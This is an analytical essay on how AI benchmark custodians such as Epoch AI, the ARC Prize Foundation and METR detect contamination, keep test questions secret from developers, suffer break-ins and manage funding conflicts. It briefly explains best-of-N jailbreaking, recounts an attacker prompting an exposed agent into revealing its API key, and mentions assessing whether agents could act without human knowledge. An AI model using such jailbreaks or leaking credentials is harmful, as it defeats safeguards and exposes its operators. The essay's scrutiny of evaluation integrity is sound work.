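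In the spring of 2026, other companies had models suitable for comparison with OpenAI's on FrontierMath. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists scores on Tiers 1–3 of 50.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro, 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 36.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator could also use several rival models to estimate each problem's difficulty, then compare OpenAI's scores on shared and held-out problems of matching difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a similar correction, using models that either predate the test or have training data verified not to contain it.

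This design corrects for unequal difficulty but doesn't make the check much more sensitive. If two models' successes were unrelated, subtracting one gap from the other would raise the standard error in Tiers 1–3 from 7.6 to nearly 11 points. But models mostly solve the same problems, so the subtraction also cancels much of the chance variation. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counted 165 problems that at least one model had solved, 140 of which were solved in at least two of the six groups of runs it compared. If two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would return to about 7.6 points, and averaging over several rivals would lower it a little further.

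Epoch AI's posts on these results give separate scores for held-out and other problems only for OpenAI's models. For rivals' models they give only totals, such as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, so readers can't tell whether Deep Think also did better on the held-out problems.

The totals for one of Google's systems do allow a partial reconstruction. *AI co-mathematician* reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and failed on only two that an earlier system had solved. GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved 11 held-out problems, so Google's system must have solved at least 9 of them and at most 14 of the 28 shared ones. By the same reasoning, it solved at most 18 held-out problems and at least 5 shared ones. Its score on the shared problems could therefore be anywhere from 5 points higher to 72 points lower than its score on the held-out ones. That makes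 it unlikely that the shared problems were much easier for a system without access, but GPT-5.4 Pro's gap of −30 points is well within that range, so the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI gained anything.

Epoch AI could settle more of this with little effort. It has the result for every problem in its own runs, and it could publish two counts for each rival without revealing any questions.

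### When models solve nearly everything

The check stops working as scores approach 100%. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4. That version has 41 private problems, so the model missed one. If the correction left the old proportions roughly intact, about 24 of the 41 are shared and 17 are held out. The model would then have scored either 96% on the shared problems and 100% on the held-out ones, or 100% on the shared problems and 94% on the held-out ones. Neither result would show whether access raised the score, because the difference comes from a single problem.

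A comparison with rivals doesn't help much either. In the same announcement, Claude Fable 5.1's score is 87.8%, or 36 of the 41 problems. Even if GPT-6 Astra solved all of those plus four more, and all four were among the 24 shared problems, chance would produce that pattern about one time in ten.

Anthropic led the corrected benchmark in June 2026 without any access to the private problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. An earlier Anthropic model had scored below 10% on Tier 4 at the start of 2026. A Tier 4 contributor also writes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models are close together near the top. Access therefore isn't needed to explain OpenAI's current scores. Only the older results, from when models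 were solving a quarter to a half of the problems, could show whether access helped OpenAI reach high scores sooner.

### Scores from the developer and from the custodian

OpenAI's o3 prompted a different comparison, between the developer's own score and the custodian's. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% in December 2024. Epoch AI released its findings on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that o3 scored only about 10% in Epoch AI's test. The smaller o3-mini, at its high setting, scored 11% in that test, also well below OpenAI's figure.

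The most important innocent explanation is that Epoch AI tested a different version of o3 from the one behind OpenAI's December results. The ARC Prize Foundation said that the public model was tuned for chat and that every released version used less computing power than the earlier one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use. The December results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's, so a careful reader could have seen that the headline number depended on generous conditions.

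Epoch AI offers three further explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing during the test, or a different set of problems, since it may have tested on an early set of 180 while Epoch AI used 290. The different problem set could probably explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and o3 solved none of the others, it would still have scored about 16%.

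Extra computing can raise a score much more. Epoch AI made 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3. The model solved 29% of the problems in the first run, and after eight runs it had solved 43% at least once. A developer can't report the 43% as an ordinary score, but it can let the model make many attempts and submit the most common answer, which may raise the score part of the way from 29% to 43%. Smaller changes in computing matter too. With a tenth of the token budget, GPT-5 had scored 25%, four points lower. It had run out of tokens on only 3% of problems, so at least one point of the difference was probably luck.

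A gap between the developer's score and the custodian's is weak evidence of contamination, because a model that has memorized answers scores higher on both tests. The gap would point to contamination only if the version OpenAI tested had trained on the problems and the released version had not. Epoch AI's test did show that people using the released o3 shouldn't have expected the performance OpenAI had announced.

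A match between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's doesn't show whether OpenAI's access helped the model. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 50.0% on Tiers 1–3, the same as Epoch AI's figure. This suggests that OpenAI reports its results accurately, unless OpenAI copied the number.

### ARC Prize's agreement rule

The ARC Prize Foundation uses a comparison of this kind to decide whether to accept new scores. Outside researchers can submit open-source systems for its puzzles, and the foundation tests selected ones on its semi-private tasks. It accepts a score only if the system does about equally well on the public and semi-private tasks. A system tuned to the public tasks should do noticeably worse on the semi-private ones.

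ARC Prize Foundation policy sets a different limit for each version of the benchmark, because the relative difficulty of the two sets varies:

| Version | Relative difficulty | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public tasks easier | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Closely matched | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Public tasks harder | 15 points |

The foundation commits to these limits in advance, but Epoch AI's posts on OpenAI's models set no comparable threshold. The foundation also acknowledges unequal difficulty, while a plain comparison of the two FrontierMath groups treats them as equally difficult.

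The limits are fairly crude. They apply to the absolute difference, so a system that did 14 points better on the public ARC-AGI-3 tasks would pass, even though a system that hadn't overfitted should do worse on them. The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 is too strict. With 100 tasks in each set and scores around 50%, luck alone would put a system that hadn't overfitted outside the limit about two times in three. The foundation can tolerate some false alarms, since wrongly rejecting a score does less harm than endorsing a bad one, but a failure under this rule isn't good evidence of overfitting.

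The foundation also tracks how the gap between public and semi-private scores changes over time for the models it tests. It reasons that developers can always train on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores start to catch up, those tasks may have leaked. Like comparing rivals, tracking the change removes any fixed difference in difficulty. But the gap also narrows when models get good at both sets. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves almost no room for a gap, whether or not any tasks have leaked.

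## How secret questions leak, and how to test without handing them over

The ARC Prize Foundation can tell from a narrowing gap that its tasks have leaked, but by then it is too late to protect them. Leaks are hard to prevent because most leading models are closed, meaning the developer doesn't share the weights. To test a closed model, a custodian has to send its questions to the company that would gain most from seeing them in advance.

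### What the developer is left holding

In an ordinary test, the developer can save the questions and the model's replies, but not the answer key, because the custodian marks the replies itself. With the questions alone, the developer could still write similar ones for training, or work out the answers and test its next model on the same questions.

The missing answer key matters less as models improve. If a model scores 40%, most of its answers are wrong and the developer doesn't know which, so training on them would mostly teach mistakes. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the foundation's puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. A log of that run would contain correct solutions to nearly every task. OpenAI has little left to gain on ARC-AGI-2 with its best model, but any developer with such a log could use it to train a smaller, cheaper model.

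A developer can also write similar questions from the public examples and train a model on them, because secrecy protects only the exact questions. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reported that it improved much less over the earlier Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning. In a Witness game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

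Custodians can protect those in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to trust whom.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface with zero data retention | Developer's or cloud company's servers | The custodian trusts the developer to delete the questions |
| Submitted code, run offline | Custodian's or contest host's machines | The entrant trusts the custodian with its code |
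| Open weights | Custodian's machines | The custodian needs no promise from the developer |
| Sealed hardware | A machine that neither side can look inside | Both trust the chip maker and the software they agreed on |
| Encrypted computation | Several computers, none of which sees the data | Both trust the cryptography and, in some versions, that the computers' operators won't collude |

### Promises to delete

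The ARC Prize Foundation divides its tasks into three groups by who can see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation sends the semi-private tasks to developers' servers when it tests commercial models. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks, which the foundation uses to decide its prize contest.

The semi-private tasks reach many developers. The foundation's results table has 38 entries from 14 developers, dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026, and many entries cover several models or settings. Suppose each developer had a 2% chance of keeping the tasks, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows why the foundation expects some leakage even if it has good reason to trust each company.

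A custodian can't check whether a developer is keeping its promise of zero data retention. The best reason to believe the promise is that the developer has a commercial incentive to keep it. Banks, hospitals and law firms buy the same guarantee for their own secrets, and a developer caught breaking it would lose far more than it could gain from a set of puzzles. This incentive protects better against deliberate cheating than against accidents, such as a debugging log left on by mistake.

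In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) advises companies to ask whether the guarantee covers logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts and replies. A custodian should ask the same, because a log of the model's replies alone can reveal much of a question.

ARC Prize also signs confidentiality agreements with developers where applicable, and tells them not to use its tests as a development tool. It accepts commercial services only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month, reasoning that companies with many customers are under pressure to build models that do well on more than one benchmark. It turns off web search during tests because a model's search queries could expose parts of a task online. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath despite this risk.

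### When Anthropic kept the prompts

In June 2026 a safety measure conflicted with the foundation's demand for zero data retention. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and announced that it would keep every prompt and reply for at least 30 days. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's page on the rule, zero data retention was not available for Fable 5 on any platform, so customers couldn't get it by renting the model through a cloud company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocked requests to Fable 5 until the customer turned on a setting that allowed AWS to share data with the model's provider.

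The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on these terms but said it would post the results if it could test the model without handing over the questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Other evaluators published scores, including Vals AI, a company that uses both public and proprietary tests. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, but the retention rule stayed, as Lutkus (2026) warned readers in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.

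Anthropic wanted the data because some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each variation may look like an odd but harmless prompt. The attack shows up only when someone compares them, which is impossible if the system deletes every prompt immediately. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread across many requests.

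Anthropic also barred its staff from reading stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in controlled cases, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. In a passage quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. One commenter there objected that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases". The exceptions were flagged material and anything the law required Anthropic to keep.

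How much the June rule increased the risk for the ARC Prize Foundation is debatable, because the foundation had to rely on Anthropic's word either way. But under the rule, a copy of the tasks would have existed for at least a month, while a developer that keeps a promise of zero data retention has no copy left to steal or misuse. The foundation also required zero data retention from every company it tested, so an exception for Anthropic would have given the others grounds to ask for one.

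This rule would have protected hazard tests less than other tests. They contain questions about biological weapons and cyberattacks, which Anthropic's automated systems look for. Anthropic could store flagged prompts for more than 30 days, and a human reviewer could read them. Anthropic was therefore most likely to keep and read the questions that would do the most harm if they leaked.

Both organizations had reasonable positions. Anthropic needed to store requests to look for patterns across them, but the foundation could not keep its tasks secret if Anthropic stored them. A promise to use the data only for safety didn't resolve the conflict, because the foundation objected to the storage itself.

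Anthropic changed course on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a new system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

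Large companies did more than test custodians to bring this about, and custodians got better terms because their needs happened to match those of these much bigger customers. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models, and in August OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts, as Willing reported. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change its stance because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. A developer loses revenue when a bank refuses to use its model, but only some publicity when a small nonprofit refuses to test it.

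The new terms don't fit custodians perfectly. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30-day retention as the default and offers zero data retention only temporarily, to eligible customers for "their own internal business applications". Anthropic can withdraw the offer. Running a public leaderboard isn't obviously an internal business application, so a custodian may need a separate agreement. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new safeguards give customers "complete privacy". For a custodian, that is an overstatement, because customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack notes, and the model still has to process each question on a machine that the custodian doesn't control.

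The foundation eventually tested Fable 5, and its results table lists scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. These are almost certainly semi-private scores, because the table also lists 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) labels as semi-private. Fable 5.1 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 98.5% and 93.8% on those tests, and 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3.

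The foundation has not made clear when it tested Fable 5 or on what terms. The table dates the result 9 June, the day the model was released, but the foundation was refusing to run the test then. It may have used the temporary offer in September or reached a private agreement earlier. It is less likely to have accepted 30-day retention, since its policy still requires zero data retention from every provider. If it waited for the September offer, the public went 12 weeks without the foundation's score for a leading model. It published scores for Opus 5, which the retention rule didn't cover, on the day that model was released.

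### Running the model where the questions are

A custodian can avoid relying on deletion by having the model run where the questions are kept. In the ARC Prize contest, for example, entrants submit their code to Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, and Kaggle runs it on the hidden tasks with no internet connection. The code reads the questions but can't send them to the entrants, who get back little more than a score.

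Even a score can leak some information. A dishonest entrant could write a program that solves or deliberately fails certain tasks so that the score encodes part of a puzzle, but this would be very slow. With 100 tasks marked right or wrong, a score has 101 possible values and so carries less than 7 bits of information. A ten-by-ten grid in ten colours contains about 332 bits, so even an entrant with perfect control over the score would need around 50 submissions to leak one grid.

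Working offline used to lower entrants' scores a great deal, because they couldn't use the strongest commercial models and had only modest hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private tasks in 2026 and that three other teams passed 85%. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% isn't much higher, but it comes from the semi-private tasks, so the comparison is rough.

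Entrants still have to do a lot of engineering to fit within the limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model with 176 billion parameters. To run it on four small data-centre chips within 12 hours, its developers removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at only three bits per parameter. With specialized software around it, the compressed model scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. That score is little evidence of how the original model would do on its own.

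The contest can't test closed models, because no leading developer would upload its most valuable asset to a contest website. It also relies partly on trust in the host. Google owns Kaggle, which runs the private tasks, and the foundation also tests Google's models. There is no sign that Google's model developers have seen the tasks, but rivals could fairly ask how Kaggle keeps the tasks from those developers.

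The foundation also tests some open-source systems outside the contest, under looser rules that let them use the internet and call commercial models. Staff read the code to check that it doesn't log sensitive information or contact unknown services. They then swap in the semi-private tasks and run the system with the foundation's own accounts. The foundation rarely accepts systems that send data to services its staff don't trust. The audit protects the tasks from the system's developers, but the provider of any commercial model the system calls still receives them.

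If a developer publishes its model's weights, a custodian can download them and run the whole test on its own machines. The developer then learns nothing about the questions, and the custodian knows exactly which model it tested. But the custodian has to pay for the hardware, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their strongest models. The foundation doesn't run even open models itself. If the developer doesn't offer its own service, the foundation sends the tasks to another company that hosts the model. That company has less use for the tasks than the developer would, but the foundation still has to trust it to delete them.

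### Sealed hardware and encrypted computation

With a closed model, the developer wants to protect the weights and the custodian wants to protect the questions. Sealed hardware, usually called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, is meant to protect both. The processor encrypts the memory in use, so even the machine's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running.

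A test in such a machine would go roughly as follows. The two sides first inspect and agree on the software that will run the test. The developer encrypts and sends its weights, and the custodian does the same with its questions. Each side checks the attestation to confirm that the machine is running the agreed software, and only then releases its decryption key. The model answers the questions inside the machine, and only the agreed output leaves it. If that output includes the model's full replies, the developer must not see them, because they may repeat the questions.

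OpenMined's pilot with Google DeepMind showed that this is possible with a proprietary model. It can add little computing time. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries, and almost none for large models and long texts. The organizational work is probably the bigger burden, because a developer has to prepare its model for an unfamiliar system and let outsiders inspect some of the software around it.

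Sealed hardware is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, describes a device built from less than $1,000 of parts that taps a server's memory. The researchers used it to extract keys that would let an attacker forge attestations. The custodian therefore has to trust the developer not to tamper with the machine if it is in the developer's data centre, while the developer risks having its weights stolen if the custodian has the machine. A neutral data centre seems the best compromise, though both sides then have to trust its staff.

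Attestation also can't show that the sealed model is the one the public uses. A developer could supply a version that uses more computing time on each question, much as OpenAI's December 2024 score for o3 came from a different version than the one it later released. To rule this out, the developer would have to run its public service on attested hardware too.

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker, but it makes running the model far slower. In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its data into random-looking pieces and gives them to several computers. The computers run the model on the pieces together, and none of them can reconstruct the weights or the questions unless enough of them collude. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) ran a language model with 7 billion parameters this way on three computers, and took about five minutes to produce one token. FrontierMath's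 standard harness allows a million tokens per run, and producing that many at that speed would take about nine and a half years for one problem. Researchers have since found faster methods, but leading models are also far larger than the one in *PUMA*.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. This would stop the developer from secretly switching models during a test. But in the ordinary version, the developer still sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof.

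### Theft from the custodian

None of these arrangements protects the custodian's own copy of the questions, which is usually stored with the answer key. If the custodian is a small nonprofit, its systems may be easier to break into than a developer's.

In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and often sees them before release, described two break-in attempts (METR, 2026). In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server. A flaw in the control software, which the researcher had used AI to write, silently turned off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its API key, the code that lets a program use a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of access to public models.

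METR was slow to notice partly because the developer had donated the access, so there was no bill to show the unusual usage. The key also had no spending limit, and METR was used to heavy traffic and strange error messages from its large tests.

In February, METR had described strong defences for its own systems, including logins that required a physical security key and, for most services, an approved device. The March attacker didn't have to get past any of them, because the researcher had put a METR key on a server outside those systems.

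The second incident involved data closer to what a custodian has to protect. In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to leading models, probed METR's public websites and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public viewer for test transcripts. A bug would have let a skilled visitor read unpublished results, including some from sensitive models that shouldn't have been in that database. METR took the viewer's database connection offline during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported it. The attackers had briefly tried the same connection, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

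METR did not report that any test tasks were stolen in either case, and the attackers seem to have wanted model access instead. That makes sense because almost anyone can use stolen credits, while a secret mathematics problem is valuable mainly to a few developers. Hazard test questions are an exception, since they could help people who have no interest in AI scores.

Transcripts can leak questions even if the question file is secure, because a full record of a test normally includes the task. METR ranks its data mainly by how much it would reveal about developers' models and business. It puts unpublished transcripts from public models in the second-lowest of four categories, where it tries to keep restrictions on its researchers light. METR calls the ranking simplified and may protect private tasks in other ways, but a custodian that followed such a ranking literally would guard a developer's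 secrets more closely than its own questions.

METR has since hired a security lead, added alerts for unusual use of its keys and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

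## How nonprofit evaluators and prize organisers are funded

Most nonprofit custodians take some kind of support from the developers they test. Epoch AI does paid work for them, the ARC Prize Foundation accepts their donations, and METR refuses their money but uses their models free of charge. The model access that an attacker stole from METR was free access that a developer had provided. If a developer dislikes a result, Epoch AI could lose paid work, the ARC Prize Foundation could lose donations, and METR could lose model access.

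| Custodian | Main source of money | What developers provide | What an offended developer could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Grants, mostly from Coefficient Giving | Fees for projects, early access to some models | Future contracts and early access |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Its founders at first, later outside donors as well | Donations and usage credits | Gifts, credits and the publicity its scores get at model launches |
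| METR | Foundations and individuals | Free usage and access to unreleased models | The access, but no part of the budget |

### Epoch AI's grants and clients

Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants. Its list of funders shows a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than two and a half times the largest grant before it. Coefficient has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, or 96% of all donations with a listed amount. The true share is slightly lower, because the list leaves out donations below $70,000 and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences.

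Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI models, and most of the money it gives Epoch AI is general support that Epoch AI can spend as it sees fit. But no other donor on the list could replace it. If Coefficient lost interest in measuring AI, Epoch AI would have to shrink drastically or sell far more of its work.

It already sells some to four of the developers whose models it tests:

| Developer | Projects |
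|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024/25); FrontierMath data audit (2026); verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); testing the AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

Epoch AI doesn't publish the prices, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. It lists these projects under "collaborations and consultations", so some may not have involved a fee. Its general policy is to charge at least as much as an industry consultant would, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and to spend any profit mainly on its public research. Before taking on a partner, it also considers whether it will keep full editorial control over what it publishes.

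Charging the full price makes sense, since a discount would amount to a gift from a charity to a large company. But the profit also gives the custodian a reason to keep the client. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both come back for more work, and a client that may return has some leverage even if the current contract gives it none. Having several competing clients discourages a custodian from favouring one of them, because that would put the others' business at risk, but it doesn't stop the custodian from being lenient with all of them.

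Public accounts don't show how much of Epoch AI's income comes from developers. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* reproduces a 2024 tax return that lists $180,010 in income, including $100,000 (56%) in payment for services. The return leaves out the $4.1 million that Coefficient Giving granted in April of that year, so it doesn't show what share of Epoch AI's total income came from services. It was the corporation's first return, and its four officers reported working one to four hours a week. Most of Epoch AI's money and staff were presumably still with another organization.

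The return shows that a single client paid the whole $100,000. One of its schedules deducts any fees above $5,000 from each client, and the deduction came to $95,000. If two clients had each paid more than $5,000, at least $10,000 would have remained after the deduction. The client's name isn't public, and the client may not have been a developer.

Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio. It says any gains would increase its capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most". If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise just as Epoch AI has more to study. This hedge is sensible, but it gives an organization that measures the AI industry a financial interest in that industry's success.

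The shares are unlikely to affect a benchmark score, since one more result on a mathematics test would hardly move a large company's share price. They matter more for Epoch AI's other work, such as its research on data centres and chips, which investors pay for. Its clients include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Epoch AI could easily name the shares on its funding page but doesn't, so readers can't tell whether they include companies that it ranks.

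### ARC Prize's donors and what they get

The ARC Prize Foundation seems to have started on its founders' money. Its tax return for 2024, which Siviq also reproduces, lists $1.1 million in donations and no income from services. Two donors almost certainly gave all of it. To measure how widely the public supports a charity, the return counts each donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support, which was $22,010 here. The total counted was $44,020, exactly twice that. The donors' names are confidential, but according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation's donor base began with just its co-founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop.

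American charities of this type normally have to draw about a third of their support from the wider public after their first five years. The foundation drew 4% of its support from the public, so it also had a legal reason to look for other donors.

On 4 November 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation announced that five AI labs were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3. The money was for more and better games, technical infrastructure and wider use by researchers. All five labs had agreed to the foundation's standard testing policy, and the foundation promised that donations would not affect how it verified scores.

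ARC Prize's home page at about that time featured Google, xAI, Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Ndea, alongside individual donors and academic advisers. *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, the foundation's donation page, listed amounts for three of those companies in March 2026. Google had given $100,000, Nous Research $25,000 and Prime Intellect $10,000, which together made up 19% of the $713,500 in donations with listed amounts. Google's gift is tiny for Google, but it equals about a third of what the foundation spent in 2024. The foundation has grown since then, and its 2025 contest alone offered $1 million in prizes.

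OpenAI isn't on the list, although Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expressed interest in collaborating on future benchmarks. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, isn't on it either, although its *ARC Prize Foundation* presents the foundation as one of Y Combinator's companies.

The foundation promises in its testing policy to disclose all donors on its donation page. In March 2026 the page omitted the founders' own donations and listed one gift of $2,500, too small to matter, as anonymous. It also did not give the size of a gift from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

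The donation page's offers to donors are a more serious problem. In its testing policy, ARC Prize promises that sponsors will get no privileged access to its unpublished tasks and no "special influence over the development of our benchmarks, roadmap, or methodologies". But on the donation page, it said that selected donors could join advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria", and that it might invite significant contributors to join its board.

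The promise about access is compatible with these benefits, since an adviser can discuss what a benchmark should measure without seeing any tasks. But the benefits conflict with the promise about influence. If the foundation listens to its donor-advisers when it designs the next benchmark, they have special influence, and if it doesn't, the advertised benefit is empty. A board seat is even harder to reconcile with that promise, because the board decides which outside results to verify and recommends how to respond to suspected cheating.

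There is no public sign that a developer has obtained either benefit. In March 2026 the page named three board members: the two founders and the president, Greg Kamradt. The testing policy is the more recent text, since it refers to a model released in September 2026, so the foundation may have withdrawn the offer by then. If it hasn't, it could resolve the contradiction by closing these roles to anyone who works for or represents a company it tests.

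Developers may also give credits or computing. The foundation accepts these only without restrictions and promises to disclose them, but its March 2026 donation page did not list them separately. They could easily be worth as much as the cash. Ten test runs at the foundation's $10,000 limit per run would cost $100,000, the same as Google's donation.

The foundation also depends on developers for publicity. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize noted with satisfaction that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC-AGI scores when describing their models. This publicity helps the foundation attract donors and contestants. Losing a developer's mentions of ARC-AGI might harm it more than losing a donation of $100,000 a year.

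### METR's free access

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it doesn't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models). Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative run by TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

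METR used to be less strict about its funding. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an undated fundraising note, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. Such employees often own shares in their companies, so METR could have drawn nearly half its budget from people who would gain if the models it assessed did well.

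METR can now afford to turn down money from AI developers. In August 2026, it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. It needs large sums because it competes with developers for the same researchers, and its founder, Beth Barnes, complained that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies was limiting its growth. Developers therefore influence METR's costs even though they don't fund it.

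OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are among the companies that have given METR free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for testing. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

Free use of public models is close to a gift of money, because METR could buy the same access. Even at the rate of the thief who stole its key, about $200,000 a week, a year's use would cost roughly $10 million, which METR could afford, with difficulty, from its $71 million in commitments. But only the company that owns an unreleased model can grant access to it, so donors can't replace that kind of support.

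METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how this dependence shaped its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how the companies themselves used and monitored AI. METR then assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. None of the companies had a right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

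METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that its need for the companies' continued cooperation affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. Until a company had approved the release of its confidential information, it could leave without any public mention. When companies wanted material removed, METR set a fairly high bar for objecting. It dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

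Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary editing, though METR might have worked harder to defend such claims if it hadn't needed the companies' goodwill. The companies' right to withdraw quietly is more troubling, because the report names four participants and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part, saw where the assessment was heading and withdrew. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", which seems right as long as these assessments are voluntary.

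Losing access would do narrower damage to a custodian than losing money. If a large donor leaves, all of the custodian's work suffers, including its tests of other companies' models. A developer that withdraws early access stops only the tests of its own unreleased models, though those are the tests it has most reason to worry about. It can do this without a public quarrel, for instance by not finding time to arrange the next test. But an evaluator with independent funding can still pay its staff and keep operating after it publishes a harsh result.

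Free access is also harder for outsiders to see than donations, which are recorded in tax returns, because a developer can grant free use of a model without sending an invoice. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which it applies to METR's relationships with labs and to its funding. Some secrecy is reasonable, since even the existence of an unreleased model can be commercially sensitive. A custodian could still publish the yearly value of the credits it receives from each company without revealing what it used them for.

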